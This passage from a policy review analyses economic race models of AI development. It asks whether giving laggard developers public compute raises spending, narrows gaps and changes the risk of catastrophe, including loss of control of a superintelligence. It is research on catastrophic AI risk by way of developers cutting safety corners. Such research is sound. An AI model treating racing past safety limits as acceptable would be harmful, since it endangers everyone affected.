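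With two developers, giving the laggard 0.25 units raises the total amount bought only if the laggard's cost is more than three times the leader's. At exactly three times, the total stays at 0.25, but the leader now buys all of it. At nine times, the gift raises purchases from 0.1 to 0.25 and private spending from 0.18 to 0.25. By the same formulas, the gift raises private spending whenever the laggard's cost is more than about 5.8 times the leader's.

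These results change in an all-pay auction. If both developers get the same free amount, whoever buys more still wins, so they buy as much as before and the free units add to total compute. Targeted access is worse because it also raises private spending. With costs of 1 and 3 per unit, giving the laggard 0.667 units free puts the two on equal terms, since the most either could then afford to hold is 1 unit. Average private spending rises from 0.333 to 1, the full value of the prize.

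Franke and colleagues also compare head starts with extra weight on a contestant's effort, which works like a price cut because each unit of spending counts for more. Weights lead to more effort than head starts in the lottery contest, but less in the all-pay auction. So the argument that free allotments are calmer than price cuts depends on luck and ideas mattering a good deal in AI development.

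Equal allotments also cancel out in Hirshleifer's difference-based contests, but one-sided allotments do not. *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests* (Knyazev and Moser, 2024) analyses such a contest with costs that rise with effort. When one of two contestants has a head start, both still make equal efforts, and a larger head start lowers the effort of each. In this model, giving free compute to a developer that is behind would make both developers work harder until they were level.

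Another model supports the same conclusion for a race made up of many separate battles. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026), an organiser who wants the most effort from two firms in a stylised research contest credits the less efficient one with some victories in advance. If the stronger firm is expected to win 75% of ten battles, it must win eight to take the prize, while the weaker firm needs only three. Compute is not the same as a victory, and the result applies only when luck largely decides each battle.

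### New entrants

Public compute may also bring in developers that would not otherwise compete. A developer's first unit of compute is worth the prize divided by its rivals' total compute. If the prize is 1 and two incumbents each have a unit cost of 1, they hold 0.5 units between them. A newcomer's first unit is then worth 2, so it stays out if its unit cost is 2 or more. Balart and colleagues give the general condition for entry, which comes from the economists Arye Hillman and John Riley. Under that condition, a third developer enters only if its unit cost is lower than the sum of the other two developers' unit costs.

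If a subsidy lowers the newcomer's cost from 2 to 1.5, the newcomer buys 0.082 units of compute and has a 14% chance of winning. Each incumbent buys slightly less, 0.245 units instead of 0.25. Total compute rises from 0.50 to 0.571, and private spending rises from 0.5 to 0.61.

A government could instead give the newcomer the same 0.082 units free. The incumbents would respond the same way, because they care how much compute a rival has, not who paid for it. The newcomer would not buy more at its full cost of 2. Total compute would again be 0.571, but private spending would fall slightly, to 0.49.

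The cost limit tightens as the number of developers grows. With five equal incumbents, a sixth developer will enter only if its costs are less than 25% above theirs. A modest price disadvantage is then enough to keep a company out, and it may take only a modest subsidy to bring that company in.

Helping one laggard can also drive out another. If three developers have costs of 1, 3 and 3, all of them compete and total compute is 0.286. If a government cuts one laggard's cost to 1, the other drops out because it can no longer compete profitably, but total compute rises to 0.5.

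More rivals do not lead to more spending in every model. In *Search Contests*, adding rivals makes each one search less and leaves total spending unchanged. Balart and colleagues note that an additional contestant may reduce total effort under Amegashie's formula. For example, if every developer has a cost of 1 and gets 0.2 units free, two developers buy 0.1 units in total, while three buy only 0.067. Total compute, including the free units, still rises from 0.5 to 0.667. A larger field may also change how careful each developer is, but studying that effect requires a model that includes safety.

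### A race that only the strongest enter

Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri reach a starker result about entry in *The race for an artificial general intelligence: implications for public policy* (2020). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with abilities comparable to a human's across all kinds of problem. In their model, two teams invest x1 and x2, and team 1 wins with probability

a·x1 / (b + x1 + x2).

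Here a is the best chance the team's technology could give it, and b reflects how hard the research is. Both can differ between teams, and possibly no team succeeds. Naudé and Dimitri call it an all-pay contest because all teams pay whether they win or lose, but the biggest investor is not certain to win.

The model makes the unusual assumption that each team maximises its chance of winning, as long as it does not expect to lose money. With a prize of 1 and a unit cost of c, a team breaks even when the two teams' total investment reaches a/c − b. The team with the higher limit invests until the total reaches that limit. Any investment by the other team would then lose money, so it stays out.

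If a is 1 and b is 0.1 for both teams, and their costs are 1 and 3, the limits are 0.9 and 0.233. The leader invests 0.9 and the laggard nothing. Cutting the laggard's cost to 1.5 raises its limit to 0.567, but neither team's investment changes. If its cost falls to 1, the two may divide the investment between them in any way, but the total is still 0.9. Helping the laggard does not intensify this race, because the leader was already investing up to its limit.

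Naudé and Dimitri also consider a leader that maximises profit. With the same numbers, it invests only 0.222, so the laggard invests 0.011. In this case, cutting the laggard's cost to 1.5 raises total investment from 0.233 to 0.567. So whether cheaper compute for a laggard speeds up the race can depend on whether the leader wants to make money or to win at almost any cost.

They conclude that few teams, perhaps half a dozen, will ever compete for AGI, which makes the problem of controlling it less daunting. But their theorem implies that only one team should take part unless teams are exactly tied, which fits poorly with the five frontier developers now competing with quite different amounts of compute.

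For public policy, they recommend taxing AI and using public procurement. The tax would fall on the winning AGI, with a higher rate the less friendly the system is to human interests. In the example above, a 50% tax would cut the leader's investment from 0.9 to 0.4, and a 90% tax would cut it to zero. They acknowledge that tax havens and competition between countries would make the tax hard to enforce without global coordination.

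Procurement would let governments require safety constraints and coordinate the teams. It could also provide a second prize for advanced systems that fall short of AGI. But in the paper's model, a second prize makes teams invest more and raises the chance that somebody builds AGI, which, according to the paper, makes public control more urgent. For someone who mainly wants to slow the race, the tax is a better policy than procurement.

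### Scarce chips, borrowing limits and restricted use

These models assume that anyone can buy any amount of compute at a constant price. If the supply of chips is fixed, a price cut may achieve nothing. Suppose two developers who are level in the race buy the entire supply of 0.5 units at a price of 1, and a government then offers to pay half. Both try to buy more, which doubles the market price to 2. They end up with the same compute and spend as much of their own money as before, while the subsidy goes to the chip sellers.

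By contrast, giving 0.08 of those units to a newcomer leaves the incumbents with 0.42. They compete harder for what is left, which raises the price by 16%. Total compute cannot rise, but developers can still change how they use it. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry into more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Limits on borrowing weaken the finding that free compute replaces purchases. A small developer may face the same price as the leader but be unable to raise enough money to compete fully. If both pay 1 per unit and the laggard can afford only 0.0625 units, the leader again buys 0.1875. If the laggard then receives 0.1 units free, it still spends all its money, because it wanted more compute than it could afford, and the leader increases its purchases to 0.241. Total compute rises from 0.25 to 0.403 and private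 spending from 0.25 to 0.303. A free allotment to a laggard that is short of money can therefore intensify the race on both measures.

The formulas also assume that developers can use public compute to compete for the prize. If a programme bars commercial use and enforces the rule, its compute should be left out of the formulas, because it doesn't replace any developer's purchases or improve any developer's chance of winning. It could still affect the race indirectly, for instance if academic users published a training method that every company could copy.

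## Race models with safety: is a close race more dangerous?

Disaster risk depends on how careful developers are, as well as on private spending and total capability effort. Race models that include safety start from a trade-off between safety and performance. Testing a system, releasing it in stages and doing safety research all slow a developer down, so it can improve its chance of winning by doing less of each, which increases the risk for everyone.

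Most of these models take each developer's capability as given and predict how much safety the developer will give up. Closing the gap in these models means making capabilities more equal, and public compute does that only to the extent that capability depends on compute.

### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest race model with safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance is c − s, and the team with the highest performance builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

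A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without any hatred, for example if the loser would be driven out of business.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to the laggard, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.6, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the laggard would then need a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth less to it than the 0.3 it gets from losing. The leader wins, and the probability of disaster is 40%.

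In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap in the example shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and disaster risk rises to 80%. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

The full model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. With two teams, the average gap is μ/3, so a smaller μ puts the teams closer together and makes the race more dangerous.

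| Range of capability (μ) | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 23% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer at every range. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a pledge by all teams to give away part of the winner's profits has the same effect as lowering enmity.

Halving the range isn't quite the same as sharing compute, because μ also measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The formula for the leader's safety doesn't have this ambiguity. In this model, anything that narrows a known gap below the level of enmity makes the leader less careful.

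### When luck also matters

In reality a slightly better developer can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same trade-off but add luck. If two developers' performances are k1 and k2, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k1) / (exp(m·k1) + exp(m·k2)).

Here m is decisiveness. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the model above. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the formula becomes the Tullock contest of the earlier sections, with m in place of r and an added penalty for safety.

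For two level developers the equilibrium is easy to find. Cutting safety by a small amount h raises a developer's chance of winning by m·h/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. But the cut also makes the developer's own victory less safe, which costs h in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting m·e·s/4 equal to 1/2 gives

s = 2 / (m·e),

again up to a maximum of 1. Level developers therefore take full precautions if decisiveness is low enough, whereas with no luck at all they take none.

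The table solves the model for two developers who know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1.

| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | Best performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 59% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 55% | 71% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 18% | 0% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The exceptions are races with a wide gap, where a leader who is certain to win can be careful without risking the win.

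In the three more decisive columns, closing the gap raises disaster risk. At m = 2, closing it lowers the risk from 8% at a gap of 0.5 to zero, because evenly matched developers gain too little from cutting corners to do so. A developer that is behind still cuts corners, because it will probably lose otherwise and luck matters enough that it sometimes wins.

In this model, equal access to compute could thus raise disaster risk by bringing rivals closer, but also lower it if it makes the race less decisive. As with spending, we can calculate how far decisiveness, m, would have to fall to offset the added risk. If m starts at 10 and the gap at 0.5, closing the gap raises the risk from 58% to 80%, and m would have to fall by about half, to 4.8, to bring it back down. If the gap starts at 0.3, m would have to fall by about a third.

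A free allotment may not have this second effect. It makes buying more chips less decisive, but a developer that skips safety work still gets faster progress from all its chips, including the free ones. The reward for skipping safety work may therefore be as large as before.

In the logarithmic version, if free compute raises the leader and laggard from 3 and 1 units to 5 and 3, as in the earlier example, the gap in capability shrinks from 1.1 to 0.51. Disaster risk rises from 12% to 47% if m = 5, but only from 7% to 8% if m = 2. These figures assume that dropping all precautions is worth as much as having 2.7 times the compute, which follows from the units and is not an estimate.

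In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager expect a lead to be less decisive if nobody knows which methods will work than if AI advances mainly by running known methods on more compute. On this view, sharing compute is most dangerous when winning depends most on compute.

### What rivals know about each other

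In both models a close race is dangerous because the rivals know it is close. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging up to 2, the risk of disaster is 42% if both teams' capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own and zero if neither knows even that. They call the increase in risk from knowing more an information hazard.

However, whether public or private information is riskier depends on enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information. A weak team that can't see its rival may take risks in the hope that the rival is weak too.

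Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the ranking also depends on decisiveness (m). When capabilities become public, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut safety sharply. In one set of simulations, public information is more dangerous only if m is above about 6, because below that the calming effect on distant rivals is stronger.

They illustrate this with Cold War races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own programme and reached orbit four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. The Soviet Union had boasted of its missiles without showing how many it had, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four, and the United States had 40.

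These cases show that beliefs about a rival can speed up a race, but they are weak evidence about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, and the missile case is mainly about how many weapons each side built. The cases do suggest that a public compute programme that publishes its allocations changes what developers know about each other as well as what they have. The danger could come from announcing that a laggard has caught up.

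### When the laggard can't afford to wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race over many periods. Two states learn about a technology and decide each period whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. At the highest of three levels of knowledge, the technology is completely safe and certain to win. At the lower levels, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better.

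The important assumption is that a state's risk from deploying a given version falls as its knowledge grows. A laggard at level 1 has only the basic version and barely understands it. A state at level 2 can deploy an equally powerful version with much less risk.

The paper's main chart uses an 11% chance of disaster each time a state deploys a version at the limit of its knowledge, and a 1% chance for a version one level below that. If each deployment of the basic version also has a 14% chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster, then a deployment that ends the race is a disaster nearly four times in five for a laggard and one time in 14 for a state at level 2.

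With these numbers and a 1% chance per period of reaching the next level, the model gives the following probabilities that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity | Leader at level 2, laggard at level 1 | Both at level 2 | Behaviour while there is a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | Both wait for the safe version |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% | Both wait, but deploy if they become level |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | Leader deploys, laggard waits |
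| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% | Both deploy |

When enmity is low or moderate, a race with a gap is at least as safe as a tied one, because a laggard that doesn't greatly mind losing would rather wait than gamble. Once enmity passes about 0.8, the laggard deploys a technology it barely understands, and catching up would make the race much safer. In this example, closing the gap adds at most a few percentage points of risk when enmity is low but removes about 34 when it is high.

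Stafford and colleagues prove that the effect reverses at a threshold in the product of enmity and the basic version's chance of ending the race. Even a bitter rival waits if the basic version is too weak to win. Their proof requires that the basic version, which is weaker but better understood, be quite safe, that the riskier version have an intermediate chance of disaster, and that knowledge advance either slowly enough or quickly enough. Numerical checks suggest that a tie is safer at high enmity under a wider range of conditions. Similar results hold if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, or if no level of knowledge eliminates the risk.

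When there is more than one equilibrium, the findings describe the safest one. Real rivals might not reach it, so the actual risk could be higher.

The effect of public compute depends largely on whether the laggard catches up in knowledge or only in computing power. In this model the laggard becomes safer because it gains knowledge. Chips alone could make the laggard's existing technology more powerful without helping it understand that technology better, and this would bring a hostile laggard closer to the point where it gambles. Stafford and colleagues warn that a laggard too weak to compete becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. Partial help could therefore be worse than either no help or full parity.

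The same paper gives a reason for caution about public compute for safety research. If a powerful version of the technology is too risky to use, making it slightly safer can lead states to deploy it, which raises the total risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, this happens when the risk per deployment drops below about 17%. Larger safety improvements reduce total risk, and at high enmity even small ones are more likely to help, because the states would have deployed the technology anyway.

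Stafford and colleagues don't recommend that outside governments manipulate the gap as a general policy. They think it may be better to reduce enmity or give both sides reasons not to deploy. Lower enmity never increases disaster risk in their model, whatever the gap.

### Why the models disagree

Laggards are tempted to cut corners in all three models, and in an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind cut corners more often. The models differ in whether a reckless laggard can do any damage. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the laggard never wins in equilibrium when capabilities are public. The laggard's willingness to take risks matters there only because it frightens the leader, most of all when the two are close. If luck or early deployment gives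 the laggard a real chance of going first, its own carelessness can also cause a disaster, and parity can be safer than a wide gap.

A loser might also cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's. Both then take fewer precautions, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own choices. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, m = 5 and enmity is 1, disaster risk is 80% for every gap from 0 to 0.4, because the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows and the laggard becomes less careful by the same amount.

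*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a more pessimistic case with two national AI programmes. If both race at full speed and run to completion, the probability of catastrophe is 99%. When the leader pauses for 12 months but continues its safety research, and the follower races on, the probability falls only to 94% if the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, and to 62% if it is equally productive. These figures reflect the scenario's assumptions more than they forecast real risk, but they show how much can depend on the follower's knowledge of safety, which chips alone don't provide.

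The models also differ in what developers can do. In the first two, developers choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other's restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a choice between racing to build superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Racing carries a 15% chance that the winner loses control of the superintelligence. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning but doesn't end its programme.

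Suppose that losing is worth nothing, luck matters moderately (σ = 0.2) and a catastrophe is 1.5 times as bad as winning is good. If the states are level, the model has two stable outcomes: both pause, or both race and run the 15% risk. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both act alike, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, wins 19% of the time and causes a catastrophe with a probability of about 3%. Parity could therefore be safer or more dangerous than this gap, depending on whether the states trust each other to pause. If a catastrophe were less than about 0.76 times as bad as winning is good, level states would both race.

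Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for firms that can continuously adjust their speed and watch each other. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the most capable system gets ahead of it. When the danger is great enough, the leader may slow down or pause until the follower catches up, after which both advance no faster than safety knowledge allows. Because both firms hold back once they are level, a policy that closed the gap sooner might help.

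In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that outcome depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and joint restraint are equilibria, and a firm that slows down alone just loses its lead. Unconditional racing stops being an equilibrium only at high risk. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms facing a high shared risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do.

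Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new system until release can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate risk, restraint then survives only if the delay before the rival responds is short. Publishing how much compute each developer has can set off a rush to cut corners in the one-shot models, but it could help developers hold back when they can react to each other.

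## Race models with safety: compute prices, resources and the number of developers

Public compute can change what developers pay for compute, how much of it each one has, and how many of them can compete. Most of the models in the previous section leave these changes out. More compute doesn't necessarily make a race more dangerous, because developers can use it for safety as well as capability.

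### When cheaper compute makes a race safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that puts Xp units into performance reaches a level of

p = B · Xp^β,

where B is its productivity and β sets how fast performance grows with compute. If it puts Xs units into safety, its safety is

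s = A · Xs^α / p^θ.

Here A and α have the same roles for safety research. The trade-off parameter θ sets how much harder a more capable system is to keep safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer puts more compute into safety. The trade-off can be weak or even reversed if only safe products sell, and Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars.

The model measures safety as odds, so s = 19 means odds of 19 to 1 against the developer causing a disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so this is a Tullock contest with decisiveness β. The winner gets a prize, but if there is a disaster, no one gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

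When the developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely, and cutting it makes a disaster more likely, if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. Halving the price lets a developer double both uses of compute for the same money, which multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If θ = 2, that factor is 0.71, and odds of 19 to 1 against disaster would fall to 13 to 1. Developers respond by moving some money from performance to safety, but not enough to undo the loss. If there are two developers and a disaster costs each of them as much as the prize is worth, the odds settle at 17 to 1. If θ = 0.5, the factor is 1.19 and cheaper compute makes the race safer. If θ = 1, disaster risk does not change, even though total capability effort doubles, as it did under a price cut in the plain contest.

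The next table shows the disaster risk under these assumptions when the leader has a unit cost of 1 and the laggard has a unit cost of 3, for each of the gap-closing policies compared earlier. Either developer can cause a disaster on its own. In each column, A is set so that the risk is 9.8% when both unit costs are 1.

| Unit costs (leader, laggard) | Policy | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
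| 1 and 3 | None | 10.6% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 1 and 1 | Help the laggard | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 and 2 | Meet halfway | 10.9% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 3 and 3 | Hinder the leader | 11.5% | 9.8% | 8.1% |

At θ = 1, the general level of prices has no effect, so the rise from 9.5% to 9.8% comes entirely from making the rivals equal. At θ = 2, helping the laggard adds 1.2 percentage points of risk but meeting halfway adds only 0.1, so most of the extra risk comes from cheaper compute rather than closer rivalry. At θ = 0.5, cheaper compute lowers risk by more than closer rivalry raises it. Equality would matter more in a more decisive contest than this one, which has a β of only 0.5.

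Whether cheaper compute raises or lowers the risk depends mainly on θ, and there is little evidence about its value. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate it. They cite work from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but acknowledge that researchers know far less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does. If systems become much harder to control as they become more capable, θ is probably high, and cheaper compute would probably raise the risk.

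### Who gets the subsidy

A government could also charge developers different prices, as cloud companies do when they give a partner a discount. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the risk of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. Equal access rules out such a subsidy, which works only if the other developers are far behind.

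A smaller subsidy to the same developer can increase the risk. Unless θ is low, the risk first rises as the price the developer pays falls, for the same reason as under a general price cut, and starts to fall only when the developer's lead is large. The guarantee of safety also assumes that developers gain nothing from capability except a better chance of winning. If they value having advanced AI sooner for its own sake, a developer with no rivals left would still push for more capability, and safety would no longer be guaranteed. Frontier developers probably do value having it sooner, since better models can bring in more revenue even without a rival.

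Jensen and colleagues examine subsidies of ordinary size using two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute. The subsidy halves the recipient's compute price. When θ is moderately high, subsidising only the more productive developer is the safest choice, because its wider lead relieves some of the competitive pressure and lets it invest more in safety. Subsidising the less productive developer narrows the gap when both have strong reasons to neglect safety, and each then gives up safety to keep pace with the other. When θ is higher still, the safest choice is to subsidise neither.

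As in the previous section, much depends on whether the loser can also cause a disaster. If it can, the advice reverses at low θ, and subsidising the weaker developer is safer. Both developers are willing to invest in safety at low θ, but widening the gap between them pushes the weaker one to neglect it in order to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the weaker developer's carelessness matters less, and helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

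Jensen and colleagues find that it is safer to subsidize the developer that cares most about safety if "caring" means believing that safety takes a lot of work, if only the winner can cause a disaster, and if the developers' beliefs are far enough apart. When their beliefs differ only somewhat, the same subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

If caring more about safety means expecting a disaster to be worse, subsidising the less worried developer is often better. That developer responds more strongly to competition, so a lead relaxes it more, and its cautious rival won't give up much safety to catch up. Subsidising the cautious developer provokes the other into cutting corners, and the cautious developer's extra care may not make up for that.

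Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model algebraically, so they checked each claim by computer for many combinations of parameter values. The claims are therefore regularities in the model, not theorems. The model treats compute as the only input to AI development and doesn't let developers enter or leave the race.

### More developers in the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making AGI safe. If more firms split the same total resources, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

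There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of AGI to the firms, after allowing for the risk, changes from positive to negative, but they race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, though they might simply expect the benefits to exceed the risks.

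Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources can reduce the risk because firms use part of them for safety, while above it they increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for consolidation in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A programme meant to give many developers the means to train frontier models would instead add competitors, and could push their number past the critical one.

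In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached an almost opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In the model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a Tullock contest, but loosening them past an unknown limit causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted technology. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival can therefore loosen its restrictions to match without adding danger, so in equilibrium all developers are equally reckless. How reckless they can be depends on the developer that most wants to win.

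In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. With N developers, decisiveness m and a prize worth v times what a catastrophe costs, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N²·(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)·m·v)).

The table uses a prize worth a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe.

| Developers | Catastrophe risk, m = 3 | Catastrophe risk, m = 30 |
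|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

In this model, a single developer would take no risk, two developers take the most, and each further rival makes the race safer. A developer with a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, so it gains less from taking risks as the number of rivals grows. The harm it would suffer from a catastrophe stays almost the same, whereas in ordinary pollution problems each polluter bears a smaller share of the damage when there are more polluters.

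The result requires the gain from winning to be no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn considers this a mild condition, since almost nobody would accept an even chance of death for any prize. A company that counts only its own profits might not meet it, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If the gain from winning is four times the loss from a catastrophe and m = 3, a third developer raises the risk from 50% to 53%. For any number of developers, there is also an equilibrium in which all of them are completely reckless, so these percentages are the best one can hope for.

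The two models make different assumptions about new developers. In Polborn's model, a new developer takes no resources from the others and adds no danger unless it is more reckless than they are. That fits a world in which every company approaches the same unknown limit. Adding developers is more likely to raise the risk if each company's systems could fail in their own way, or if the companies compete for the same scarce chips. Both conditions seem closer to the present AI industry.

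The table also shows that decisiveness (m) affects the risk far more than the number of developers does. Going from two developers to ten cuts the risk by about half in the right-hand column, while lowering m from 30 to 3 cuts it by more than four-fifths. But m here measures the advantage gained from looser restrictions, and free compute may not reduce that advantage.

### What a fourth laboratory would change

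Gan's scenario puts numbers on both the field of rivals and decisiveness. It covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. A lab will slow down only if a month of delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction the hurdle and finds that it equals

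N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

In this formula, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much value the labs lose by waiting a month), and κ (kappa) is decisiveness, which sets how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain is π. If the winner gets Π and every lab that survives also keeps B, then π = Π/(Π + N·B).

The baseline has three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B, so π is one half and the hurdle is 8.3% a month. A racing lab would therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by every lab would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If a rule bound all the labs, waiting would not change any lab's position in the race, so the hurdle would be just r and a cut from 75% to 74.9% would be enough.

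Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from discounting and 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

| Labs | Decisiveness | Hurdle per month | Compute put into capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Baseline | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | Half | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
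| 3 | Baseline | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 3 | Double | 15.8% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 4 | Baseline | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, one binding rule | Baseline | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's scenario, then, a fourth lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, while halving decisiveness with three labs lowers it to 49%. If public compute brought in a fourth lab as strong as the others and also made the contest less decisive, the formula shows how large the second effect would have to be. With four labs and Π = 3B, π is 3/7. The hurdle stays at its three-lab level if

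4r + κ′ · 3 · 3/7 = 3r + κ · 2 · 1/2,

which gives κ′ = 0.056 in place of 0.075. Decisiveness must fall by about a quarter. This resembles the break-even fall for private spending when a threefold cost gap closes, but the similarity is a coincidence, because the two calculations describe different changes.

Smaller falls in κ have little effect. The scenario reserves 5% of compute for safety, which caps research at 95%. Four labs are already at that cap, and their hurdle is high enough to keep them there even if it drops somewhat. An 18% fall in κ reduces research only to 75% and the probability of catastrophe only to 79%.

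The figure of a quarter depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. Gan also considers a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, instead of 75%. When racing is less dangerous, it takes less competition to make labs race, so the contest supplies a smaller part of the hurdle. A fourth lab still makes each lab count a smaller share of the danger, and weakening the contest doesn't directly change that. Decisiveness would therefore have to fall by about 42%, instead of a quarter, to compensate for the fourth lab.

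The other variation changes how danger adds up. The baseline divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so a fourth lab changes incentives without adding a new source of risk. If each lab instead brings its own danger, a fourth lab slightly lowers the hurdle at Π = 3B, because the prize is then a smaller part of what the labs stand to gain. But the total risk still rises, to roughly 83%. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that reducing decisiveness by about a fifth would bring the total risk back to 75%.

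All these figures are illustrative. The labs in the model are identical, so there is no lagging lab for public compute to help. Each lab, including any newcomer, has its own full set of machines and takes none from the others. If a government had to divide an existing stock of chips, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would be the better guide.

It is also unclear how public compute would lower κ, the strength of the market's reward for arriving early. The reward would be smaller if, for instance, customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later, but free compute doesn't affect how easily they can switch. Publishing every finding immediately would remove the contest altogether in the race model, but that is a separate policy from providing public compute.

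Finally, Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period and can't react to each other, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. In that model, if the firms are level and at the edge of what is safe, holding back together is at least as profitable as racing together if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)·(α − β).

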